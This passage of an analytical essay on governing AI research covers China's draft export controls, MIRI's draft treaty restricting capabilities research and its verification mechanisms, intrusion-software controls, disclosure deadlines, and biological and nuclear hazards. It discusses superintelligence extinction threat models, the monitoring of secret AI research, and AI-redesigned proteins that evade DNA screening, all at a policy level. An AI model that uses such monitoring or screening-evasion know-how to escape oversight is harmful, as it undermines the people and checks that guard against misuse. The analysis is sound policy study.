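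It is also unclear whether the laboratory has to register now. An open-source licence lets people abroad use the code, which looks like licensing technology for use abroad, but a paper on its own grants no licence. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports without a contract, and suggests this may refer to open-sourcing. A cautious laboratory can register, but it would have to do some paperwork and tell the ministry what it has invented.

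If the laboratory developed a new way of mutating malicious code that met the thresholds, it could not lawfully export the method, and releasing it openly would not make the export lawful. But the public-domain exclusion also covers the prohibited AI entries, so the prohibition would lose its effect once another group had published the same method, and by then attackers would have it too.

### The ministry's reasons and the objections

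The ministry defends the list mainly on security grounds. Its spokesperson warned in Global Times, a state newspaper, that tools for generating malicious code could help terrorists or other hostile groups attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and said that restrictions would help keep AI under human control. The ministry also points out that other large economies control AI exports, and insists that the list is not directed at any country. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report the ministry's assurance that companies will still be able to export the great majority of AI technology freely.

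These reasons fit the entry for malicious code much better than the entry for large models. An attacker abroad can use a restricted model through its API without an export licence, and can download the weights once the developer has released them under an automatic licence. A private transfer to a foreign company, by contrast, would get real scrutiny. This is backwards as a safeguard against misuse, but it makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies' inventions under Chinese control.

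ChinaTalk classes the large-model entry among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property. It notes that recent additions to the catalogue have mostly concerned materials such as rare earths, where China dominates production and has leverage over its customers. Chinese commentary gives some support to this reading. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts welcome the list partly because it would prevent the "outflow of core technologies". Xi Jinping has long treated protecting intellectual property and protecting national security as one aim, and argued in 2020 that the first bears on the second.

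Some foreign commentators have called the list a barrier to trade in technology. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) replies that every state may control its exports and that the critics ignore how much the draft leaves open. This reply is partly convincing, given the exclusions for published work and API access, but less so on the top-ten condition. Lawyers also have practical complaints. The law firm Akin says that neither the list of technologies nor the list of activities that exporters must register is settled.

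### The draft as a rule on research

A laboratory can usually predict whether its model will pass 10²⁶ FLOP or 2 trillion parameters, because it plans both before training starts, but it can't predict the model's ranking. A model might rank eleventh when its developers submit a paper and eighth when the paper appears, and the licence requirement depends on the rank at the time of export.

The large-model entry covers some dangerous models, but smaller models can be dangerous too. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.2 both have some hacking skill but fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Either might place in the top ten of some ranking, but the draft would not restrict them anyway because their weights are already public.

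The list would mostly not affect harmless research such as Tucano or a new optimizer tested on small models, but researchers who work on translation for China's minority languages or on voice recognition may have to check performance thresholds. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* reports that a separate Chinese control on legged robots, announced on 30 November, covers specified software and techniques but exempts motion control used in basic research. Such an exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so it could protect an unpublished method, though an official would have to judge the purpose.

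Some thresholds will become outdated sooner than others. Chinese models were still a factor of five short of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in October 2026, but models with 2 trillion parameters may soon be common. The ministry promises to remove technologies as they become outdated, and the 32 deletions it proposed in 2022 suggest that it intends to.

An inspector with a model's weights file can count its parameters in seconds, but needs the developer's records to find the training compute. Methods are harder to check, because a formula doesn't show which model it was developed for. A laboratory could invent an optimizer for a listed model, repeat the experiments on a small model, and describe only the small-model experiments in its paper. An official would then have to investigate the laboratory's work to find out whether the paper needed a licence.

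## Restricting research by its expected effect on AI capabilities

China's draft restricts a training method only if the method belongs to a listed model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, have drafted a rule that would apply to the method itself. The rule is Article VIII of a model agreement between the United States and China, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). No government has adopted the agreement, and the researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

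The agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, place runs above 10²² FLOP under inspection, and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility.

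### Why the agreement also covers research

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), relied on limiting compute. Scher and colleagues think algorithmic progress would make such a limit less effective over time. They assume that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. A cluster of 16 H100s, which its owner could keep at home without inspection, can do 10²² operations in about a week. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be able to train such a model.

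They also worry that a single discovery can arrive with little warning and bring a lot of progress at once. The transformer brought around two years of progress, according to the estimate they use. Another worry is that some approach other than today's machine learning might need far less compute from the start. They propose restricting research even though they call it "normally a bad idea."

### What Article VIII covers

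Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It has four categories:

- Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop it.
- Methods for distributed training that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits.
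- Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A reviewer can't tell by inspecting a new optimizer whether it falls into the category for training methods, because it does so only if its effect on future models would be large enough. The agreement defines the end point as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody has built such a system, so nobody knows how much closer a given optimizer brings it. By contrast, an engineer can measure whether a new chip is more efficient than the last one, and a reviewer can usually see that a method is for training a model across many sites, much as an official could see that a program kept messages secret.

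Officials would then sort restricted research into two kinds. Governments would monitor **controlled** research and make it available for international review. They would have to prevent **prohibited** research, and could not fund, supervise, teach or publish it. Article VIII contains no criterion for telling the two apart, even though the classification could determine whether an author faces a review or prison.

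The article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. This clearly protects a hospital that trains an existing type of network on X-rays. It is less clear whether the hospital is still protected if its engineers invent a better network for the purpose, because the design might also work on text. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a translation method, so the researchers could have claimed the exemption in good faith, even though the paper did more than almost any other to advance general capabilities.

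### How large an improvement has to be

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" suggest that researchers could still publish modest improvements. But in their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" or more capable. They also include better algorithms for running a finished model in the ban, while the article's category mentions only training.

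The optimizer Muon shows how much these two scopes differ. Estimates of its benefit range from needing 10–15% fewer training tokens to getting twice as much from the same compute. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the low estimate is worth one or two months of progress and the high estimate about seven and a half, compared with around two years for the transformer. Under the article's wording, Muon is probably unrestricted, though an official who believed the high estimate could argue otherwise. The commentary's wording covers any optimizer that might make training more efficient, including those that were tried and abandoned, so Muon was restricted as soon as its inventors had the idea.

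An older version of the article is closer to the commentary. *Article VIII* on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, covers any improvement to the "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or efficiency. The 2025 agreement defines that phrase to include architectures, optimizers and data curation. The older version also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for applications. The commentary may be left over from that version. The older wording is much stricter, but a researcher could tell that it covered a new optimizer.

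The narrower wording bans only dramatic improvements, but ordinary progress may consist mostly of small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find six improvements a year, each of which cuts the necessary compute by a factor of 1.2. Together they cut it about threefold, though none is dramatic. The ban would allow all six, and the compute limits would weaken as fast as Scher and colleagues fear.

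In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the past decade's gain to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. If that pattern holds, the narrower wording could restrict most progress by catching only a few large advances. But officials would have to recognise those advances early, and the transformer's full advantage appeared only at large scale. The agreement would make this harder by limiting training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, so without special permission nobody could test a new method at the scale where its importance might appear. Researchers would also have to run experiments to learn whether a method is a dramatic advance, and by then they may already have done prohibited research.

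### A standing body to decide

Scher and colleagues would leave these questions to a Research Controls division, part of the technical body that runs the agreement. Every member country would send a representative. The division would interpret the categories, answer questions from researchers, and move their boundaries as the field changes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as the body that "owns and updates" the restrictions.

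In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change what counts as restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. Article VIII refers to the procedure in Article III, but Article VIII is not on Article III's general list of articles whose definitions the technical body may propose to change.

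The division is modeled on nuclear classification, including the "born secret" doctrine, under which weapons information is secret from the moment it exists. Scher and colleagues cite the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the US Department of Energy, which they say makes the everyday decisions about what stays secret.

A standing body has several advantages. Any description of AI techniques would need regular revision, as the select agent list does. A division could respond to new kinds of AI that the drafters had not thought of, and release categories that turned out to be harmless. The technical body could test models trained under the agreement to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, which would give it some evidence to work with. A student could also ask whether an idea is covered before working on it for a year.

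But an author who asked would have to describe an unpublished method to officials from other countries, whose companies might want to use it. Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer, whereas the American nuclear rules gave the Department of Energy 90 days. An author who disagreed with the division could not appeal under the agreement, because only governments can start its procedure for raising concerns, which gives the other government five days to respond. An emergency decision could also make a project unlawful halfway through, and Scher and colleagues write that the penalties "may need to be severe".

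The division's job would also be harder than a nuclear classifier's, because it would have to forecast what other people could do with a method instead of looking a fact up in a guide. Scher and colleagues estimate attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. Most of those people, unlike nuclear weapons designers, have never needed a security clearance.

Some of their other precedents are less encouraging than they look. The US government controlled cryptography as a munition but later gave this up. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA led to limits on experiments but not on publication. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a closer precedent, because it lets the government forbid an inventor to publish or even use an invention described in a patent application. However, it applies to one application at a time, after an official has read it. In a talk, *What Would it Take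 to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher presents such treaties and laws as evidence that similar things have been done "to some extent", but warns his audience not to conclude that the proposal is normal.

### Checking compliance

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check that nobody is doing prohibited research, but deliberately leaves open which research would be prohibited.

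Eight of the mechanisms are for finding secret projects, and include whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, search warrants, polygraphs and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's leading AI companies. Inspectors could work full time in their offices, AI systems could review their code, and officials could read controlled papers before publication. Five concern the use of known AI chips. The last three are meant to stop the spread of secret methods and of AI models that could do the research themselves. Scher marks five of the 28, such as explaining the rules to researchers, as useful steps that are not verification in the usual sense.

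Based on an informal weighing of costs and benefits, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects, and automated monitoring best for declared organisations. He also expects a ban to cut effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure informal and speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. General evidence that people respond to the risk of punishment makes a large fall plausible, but it does not show whether a tenth or a third of the effort would continue.

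The estimate of how many people governments would need to watch has a better basis. It comes from the 2025 agreement, whose drafters counted 2,708 names on the technical reports or announcements of six leading models and rounded up to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. These numbers are sensible for the people who build the largest models now, but they leave out a student who might invent the next optimizer, and many innovations need too little compute for anyone to notice the experiments. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments can interview human researchers, but they would struggle to find a copy of a model on a private computer.

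Scher points out that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and that how easily a monitor can recognise a prohibited experiment depends on how the restriction is defined. His more practical examples don't require predicting effects. An AI reviewer might flag code that contains a novel training algorithm. Inspectors might check that a large training run uses only techniques on the approved list. An agreement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data to limit the model's ability to do AI research.

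An inspector can tell whether Muon is on a list without estimating how much faster it is. But a novelty test does not distinguish a useless new optimizer from a brilliant one. Under the agreement, the list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP, so an author cannot use it to determine whether publishing a paper is lawful.

### If the danger is extinction

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence justifies a rule that would normally be indefensible, one that covers thousands of harmless papers for every dangerous one, because nobody could recover from a mistake. A delayed optimizer, by contrast, can still appear in twenty years. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. If small improvements accumulate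 and nobody can pick out the important ones in advance, restricting them all is the cautious choice. Scher and colleagues hope the rule would do negligible damage outside AI.

This is a serious argument for anyone who accepts the danger. In a world of eight billion people, a research ban that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save about 80 million lives on average, which would outweigh the loss of a great many papers.

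The argument depends on that one-point reduction, which nobody has measured. The estimate should count only what a research ban would add to the limits on chips and training. If secret laboratories carried on, the ban would be just as burdensome and achieve very little. A broad category could even make secret work harder to find, because inspectors would have many more people to watch and many more accidental breaches to investigate.

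A broad ban could also hold back the research that the agreement is supposed to make time for. AI safety research uses the same training methods as other AI research. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and the division would have to decide which effect mattered more.

Vague wording is also more dangerous between governments than within one country. Article XII would allow a member to act against, among others, a state that is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of Article VIII, including by sabotage and military strikes. Scher and colleagues limit these actions to necessary and proportionate measures, normally after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. Still, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory's work would "materially advance" superintelligence, whereas a dispute about a training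 limit would at least concern a number.

The extinction argument is much weaker when a single country copies Article VIII into its own law. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The law would burden the country's researchers as much as an international ban would, but bring only a short delay. In the United States, it would also face constitutional objections.

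### The five tests

| Test | The article's wording | The commentary's scope | The approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Poorly; it depends on the size of a future effect | Mostly; nearly every general improvement is covered | Yes, if officials publish the list |
| Catches what matters | Large advances, if anyone recognises them; few small ones | Nearly all open work, but not secret work | Only in large, declared training runs |
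| Spares what does not | Yes for small gains and most applications | No | Partly; harmless new methods need approval |
| Lasts | Only if the division keeps revising it | Probably; it does not depend on today's techniques | Only with constant updating |
| Can be checked | Poorly; reviewers must forecast | Partly; reviewers can see what a method is for, but could dispute what it "might" do | Yes, by reading the training code |

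Article VIII's categories for chips and distributed training would work better than any of these, because a reviewer can tell what the research does without predicting its effects. A drafter could keep those categories and drop the one for training methods. The rule would then be much clearer, but it would not cover Muon, the transformer or most of the other algorithmic progress that led Scher and colleagues to propose restricting research.

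## Listing hazards in specific applications: exploits and pathogen design

The categories in Article VIII that a reviewer could apply without forecasting describe what the research does. A drafter can go further and name the harm. An **application-specific hazard** is information that helps directly with one identifiable harm, such as a working exploit for a particular program, the structure of a new nerve agent or a design for a bomb. Such information is rare, and a specialist can usually recognise it by reading it. It also needs little further work before it can be used. For example, an attacker who obtains a working exploit can try it the same afternoon.

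Rules that target specific hazards, such as exploits and pathogen design, restrict far less harmless work than a rule against optimizers would. But they have been harder to write than one might expect, and general-purpose models are making them easier to get around.

### The control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". Companies had been selling governments the means to break into people's phones and computers. Under the members' definition, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the equipment and programs for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They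 did not cover the software itself, so a traveller whose laptop carried a virus was not exporting a listed item.

A specialist can tell whether a program fits this definition, but people who defend computers write such programs too. Someone who finds a flaw usually proves it is real by writing a short program that exploits it. Companies also hire testers to break into their own networks. The code looks the same whether or not the network's owner gave permission.

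The American draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau said the new entries covered products for testing a network's defences and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Applicants might have had to hand over source code. The bureau would also, by default, have refused licences for anything with "zero-day" exploit capabilities, meaning the ability to use flaws that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

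Almost 300 comments arrived. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language overbroad and vague and expected it to affect his research directly. According to Learn Export Compliance, a website on export rules, other commenters described researchers who find a flaw in a foreign company's software but cannot act on it immediately.

The published-information exclusion did not help security researchers much. A careful researcher keeps a flaw secret until the maker has repaired it, so the findings are unpublished when the researcher needs to discuss them. A private email explaining the flaw to a foreign manufacturer might have needed a licence, even though posting it online for everybody, including attackers, would not have.

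The government gave up on the draft and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the three main changes that the members published in December 2017:

- The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which is closer to what an attacker does with it.
- Programs that only deliver basic updates and upgrades are exempt.
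- Technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" is exempt too.

The regulations define vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.

The American version took effect in March 2022. An exception lets exporters send the listed items to most countries without applying for a licence. It does not cover embargoed countries, many governments, or customers the exporter has reason to know will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The bureau expected about 170 extra licence applications a year and put the cost of the paperwork at $2,520, which one commenter called a gross underestimate.

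The bureau received only 12 comments on this version (Federal Register, 2022). Some commenters still found the exemption too narrow, because researchers also share information about flaws that is unrelated to fixing a particular one. The bureau declined to widen the exemption because it considered much of that sharing not subject to the controls anyway, and it promised guidance to clarify this.

The United States took more than eight years to turn the Wassenaar decision into a working rule. The negotiators kept the technical definition of intrusion software and fixed the rule mainly by adding exemptions that depend on who receives the information and why. An inspector can check the recipient fairly easily, for example by reading the researcher's email to the manufacturer, but the purpose can be hard to prove. Anyone who adopts something like China's proposed ban on exporting tools that generate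 malicious code would need a similar exemption, because defenders generate such code to test their own filters.

### A deadline for publishing software flaws

Security researchers already restrict publication among themselves through **coordinated disclosure**. A researcher privately reports a flaw to the software's maker, who has a fixed period to repair it before the researcher publishes. That period begins when the researcher reports a particular flaw, on a date both sides can prove.

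The length of the period varies. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, sets it at 45 days after the first report in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, whether or not a repair exists. It makes exceptions for cases such as flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, long allowed 90 days. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,629 flaws that makers fixed within that time, 238 that they fixed in a 14-day grace period, and 60 that the team published without a fix. Makers therefore fixed 96.9% of the flaws by the end of the grace period, which is good evidence that the threat of publication gets the kind of company Project Zero deals with to fix flaws in time.

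A licensing rule keeps information secret until an official agrees to release it, whereas coordinated disclosure makes it public unless someone finds a reason to wait. Publishing by default suits software, because its makers can often repair a flaw quickly. It also limits the damage from a bad decision, since nobody can suppress a finding indefinitely by not responding.

Disclosure periods are getting shorter, largely because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time for users to install the fix. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The team finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It could no longer negotiate over each one, so it now publishes on schedule whether or not the flaw is fixed. The deadline is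 the same for all flaws regardless of severity, and Silvanovich points out that severity does not affect whether attackers will find a flaw.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in 2027. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic sets its deadlines by severity, and it still waits 30 days after a repair comes out before sharing full technical details. Project Zero has abandoned that wait because it thinks attackers can work out the details from the repair. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that under shorter deadlines, the people who maintain software will eventually "burn out and give up".

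Coordinated disclosure is a voluntary norm, so a researcher who ignores it loses little beyond goodwill. The European Union has made some reporting mandatory, but in much narrower circumstances. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws in their products since 11 September 2026. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a dangerous flaw that nobody seems to have used does not count. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

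The EU rule does not restrict publication, but its trigger is a useful model. The trigger is an event that has already happened, so applying the rule requires no prediction. A rule meant to prevent the first attack, however, cannot use this kind of trigger.

### Toxic molecules and redesigned proteins

Biology and chemistry have had fewer cases, and two of them show what a researcher can sensibly withhold. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described the first in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used a machine learning model to propose new drug molecules and normally steered it away from those likely to be toxic. As a thought experiment for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the team steered the model toward toxic molecules instead and ran it.

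In less than six hours the model produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, although the training data did not contain these nerve agents. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some would be more poisonous than any publicly known agent.

These were computer predictions, and the team made none of the molecules. Turning one into a weapon would require finding a way to make it and obtaining the ingredients, some of which are controlled. The researchers published an account of the exercise but left out the molecules and the details that would help someone repeat it. They noted that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them.

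A rule could fairly easily cover the file of 40,000 molecules, but it is much harder to see how one could cover the rest of the experiment. Drug companies need models that predict toxicity so they can avoid poisoning patients, and the data came from public sources. The experiment was unusual only in that its goal was to find toxic molecules.

The second case concerns companies that make DNA to order. Many of them screen each order by comparing it with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Newer AI tools can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, from Microsoft and several DNA and biosecurity organisations, reported generating more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, again only on computers. They ran the variants through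 four screening programs, and some of the programs missed a large number.

The team then followed the practice of software security. It warned the suppliers of screening programs and the authorities, helped to improve the programs, and published only after suppliers had adopted the improvements. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins to test whether they work, so the danger from the remaining 3% is uncertain.

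*Science* published the paper but not all the material behind it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and methods in tiers by hazard. Applicants say who they are and why they want the material, and the organisation decides whether to grant access. Under this arrangement, called **tiered access**, the finding that screening had a gap is public, but the files that would help someone exploit it are restricted. Vetted scientists can still check the work, which they could not do if the team had deleted the material. However, tiered access binds only people who sign an agreement, and it depends on one organisation's judgement.

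Researchers without a partner in Geneva have to make such decisions themselves. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, offers them a procedure. A project leader first answers screening questions, which most projects pass quickly. For the others, reviewers rate the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales and combine the ratings in a grid. Depending on the result, the team may publish freely, leave out methods or data, or in rare cases stop the project.

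RAND needed its own procedure because federal frameworks concentrate on the select agents, while its staff also work on subjects such as AI in biology. According to the working paper, al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western scientific journals, so attackers do sometimes read the literature. The programme never produced the large attack he planned. Ratings of probability and impact can reasonably help a research institute decide about its own reports, but two careful reviewers could rate the same project differently, and a criminal court could not rely on such ratings.

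### Biological data and models

A harder question is whether to restrict the data from which a model learns biology. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, note that genetic sequences and protein structures are plentiful, while data on what they do remains a bottleneck. That makes functional data attractive to control. A rule could name, for instance, measurements of how changes in a virus affect its spread between mammals, and a reviewer could apply it by reading the data set.

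Some developers already exclude certain data from training. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released with open weights in 2025. Some biosecurity specialists would go further and grade new biological data by how much it could help a model cause harm. They would control access to the small top grade and keep everything else open.

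Restricting these measurements would also hinder vaccine designers, who want the same data a weapon maker would want. A grading system would also do little about data already on public servers. But few laboratories produce the most sensitive measurements, and they already work under biosafety rules, so restricting those laboratories is far more practical than restricting the thousands of people who might improve an optimizer.

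An American executive order of October 2023 instead based its reporting rule on the model, requiring developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers had already built genetic models above this threshold when the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Pannu and colleagues advise against using lists of pathogens to evaluate such models. They grant that lists are clear and easy to follow, and that they remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms. But lists are slow to reflect new techniques and can make people feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues would rather test what a model enables someone to do, starting with anything that could contribute to a pandemic. A rule would then depend on tests of whole models rather than on specific information.

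### Nuclear information in a model's answers

Nuclear weapons are the one subject where American law might already restrict what a model writes. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use it for that purpose. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it has only combined public sources.

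Their main precedent is the 1979 case over the hydrogen bomb article. Its writer, Howard Morland, had worked from interviews and public material. The government conceded that the underlying science was public and objected to "the exposition of certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some misgivings, temporarily stopped the magazine from publishing. Language models are also good at combining scattered facts, so the comparison is natural.

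The law is less settled than this suggests. The 1979 order was preliminary and does not bind other courts. The 2013 regulations also required a written decision by a senior Department of Energy official before privately developed information became classified, so most model answers would not be classified until an official made that decision. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability for answers based on public sources, which seems too confident when no court has decided the question.

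They also distinguish between kinds of release. If a developer keeps the weights and can filter the model's output, only the answers might be secret. If anyone can download the model and retrieve nuclear information from it, the weights, or some part of them, might count as Restricted Data from the moment of training. Nobody knows which weights hold a given fact, so a legal duty to protect some of them would in practice mean protecting them all.

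The Act makes it legally risky to test whether a model can help with a bomb, because the tester has to try to make it do so. If the attempt succeeds, the tester may be holding Restricted Data, and might break the law by describing the result to the developer. A tester without a security clearance also cannot check the result against a classification guide, and so cannot tell whether it is a real secret or a mistake. Testing is therefore left to cleared staff, whose results other people cannot read.

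A few large companies can settle nuclear questions in private conversations with the government, but Zhang and Henderson think smaller developers need a clear procedure, with published thresholds for when such questions arise. Without one, a university that wants to release a model has a reason not to check it for nuclear knowledge, even though the rule's drafters would want it to, because checking could create a secret that the university might mishandle. Zhang and Henderson add that the federal Act may override state laws on the same subject, which would have affected parts of California's S.B. 1047.

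### What a general model can rebuild

A list covers information that somebody has written down. Even before AI, a capable person could sometimes reconstruct listed information from unlisted sources, as Morland did. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public material, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work. Such people were rare, but the worry now is that a general-purpose model gives the same ability to anyone who can describe what they want, even if no paper has published the result.

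The evidence is strongest for software. When a company repairs a flaw, it has to send the repair to every user, and comparing the old and new versions shows where the flaw was. Silvanovich writes that attackers now work this out so quickly that "zero patch-to-exploitation time is a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of their behaviour. Even if every list of hazards included an exploit, anyone with a good model and the public repair could still obtain it. Anthropic reports that independent rediscovery of the same flaw is becoming more common as models improve. Neither gave a rate with its announcement, and both work on finding flaws with AI, so they see the trend early and perhaps where it is strongest.

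According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google's threat analysts saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication.

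But only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were seen in attacks. Most of the growth seems to come from flaws that were already public, and the analysts say only that it is "possible" that AI tools explain it. These figures support shorter deadlines, but keeping a new flaw secret for a few weeks is still useful because it gives the maker time to prepare a repair.

The evidence for biology is thinner. The 2022 model produced VX without having seen nerve agents in its training data, a clear example of a model producing a listed item from unlisted ones. In late 2025 a group that included Pannu tested whether leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data was a lasting safeguard. The group partly undid the exclusion by training the open model further on the missing kind of data. The model regained a modest ability to make predictions about human viruses, though on one test it did only a little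 better than guessing.

Pannu and colleagues gave an example of what AI might do for each kind of dangerous ability that earlier advisers had identified in the life sciences. Only one example, on evading immunity, had been fully demonstrated. The others were still in development or existed only as computer predictions.

How much a leak matters depends on what an attacker still needs afterwards. Someone who has reconstructed a bomb design still needs plutonium. Someone with a dangerous genetic sequence has to order DNA from a supplier who may screen it, and then needs laboratory skill. Someone with a working exploit needs only an internet connection. Because an exploit is so close to use, it is the easiest of the three to recognise, but there is also almost nothing left to stop an attacker once a model has reproduced it.

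### The lists against the five tests

| Test | Intrusion software after 2017 | Coordinated disclosure | Tiered access to biological data | Nuclear information in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Mostly; the edges of the exemption are unclear | Yes, the clock starts with the report | Partly; reviewers judge which files are sensitive | Poorly, without a clearance |
| Catches what matters | Partly; published tools are outside it | Only flaws that someone reports | The withheld files, but not copies made afresh | Only if somebody recognises the answer |
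| Spares what does not | Yes | Yes, since everything comes out | Yes, the paper is public | Unclear; public facts in combination may count |
| Lasts | So far, since 2022 | Yes, but with ever shorter deadlines | Too early to tell | Yes, the subject changes little |
| Can be checked | Partly, from who received the information | Yes, from the dates | Yes for access, less so for later use | Only by cleared reviewers |

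The first test conflicts with safety for exploits and protein designs, though it did not for germs or valves. A list specific enough for authors to know exactly what it forbids would also help attackers know what to look for. The nuclear guides are secret for this reason. A public regulation can name plague because the name does not help anyone obtain it.

A drafter can reduce the conflict by publishing broad categories and letting a small group of vetted people settle the details, as the tiered arrangement for the protein data does. This works for a few hundred files a year, but it would not work for a model that millions of people use, because nobody reads each answer before it appears and the number of possible harmful answers has no limit.

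## Compute thresholds on models in place of limits on papers

Nobody can list every harmful answer a general-purpose model might give or forecast what a new optimizer will contribute to. Governments that want to act anyway have mostly left papers alone and regulated models, starting with those trained with the most compute. Under this approach, a student can publish an optimizer without permission, while a company that uses it in a very large training run takes on legal duties for the resulting model.

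A **compute threshold** is a rule that applies once training compute passes a stated amount. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 32,000 modern GPUs busy for 90 days, if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that costs around $140 million. Nobody trains at this scale by accident, and few organisations can do it, so a rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP affects almost no one in the field.

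### The thresholds in law

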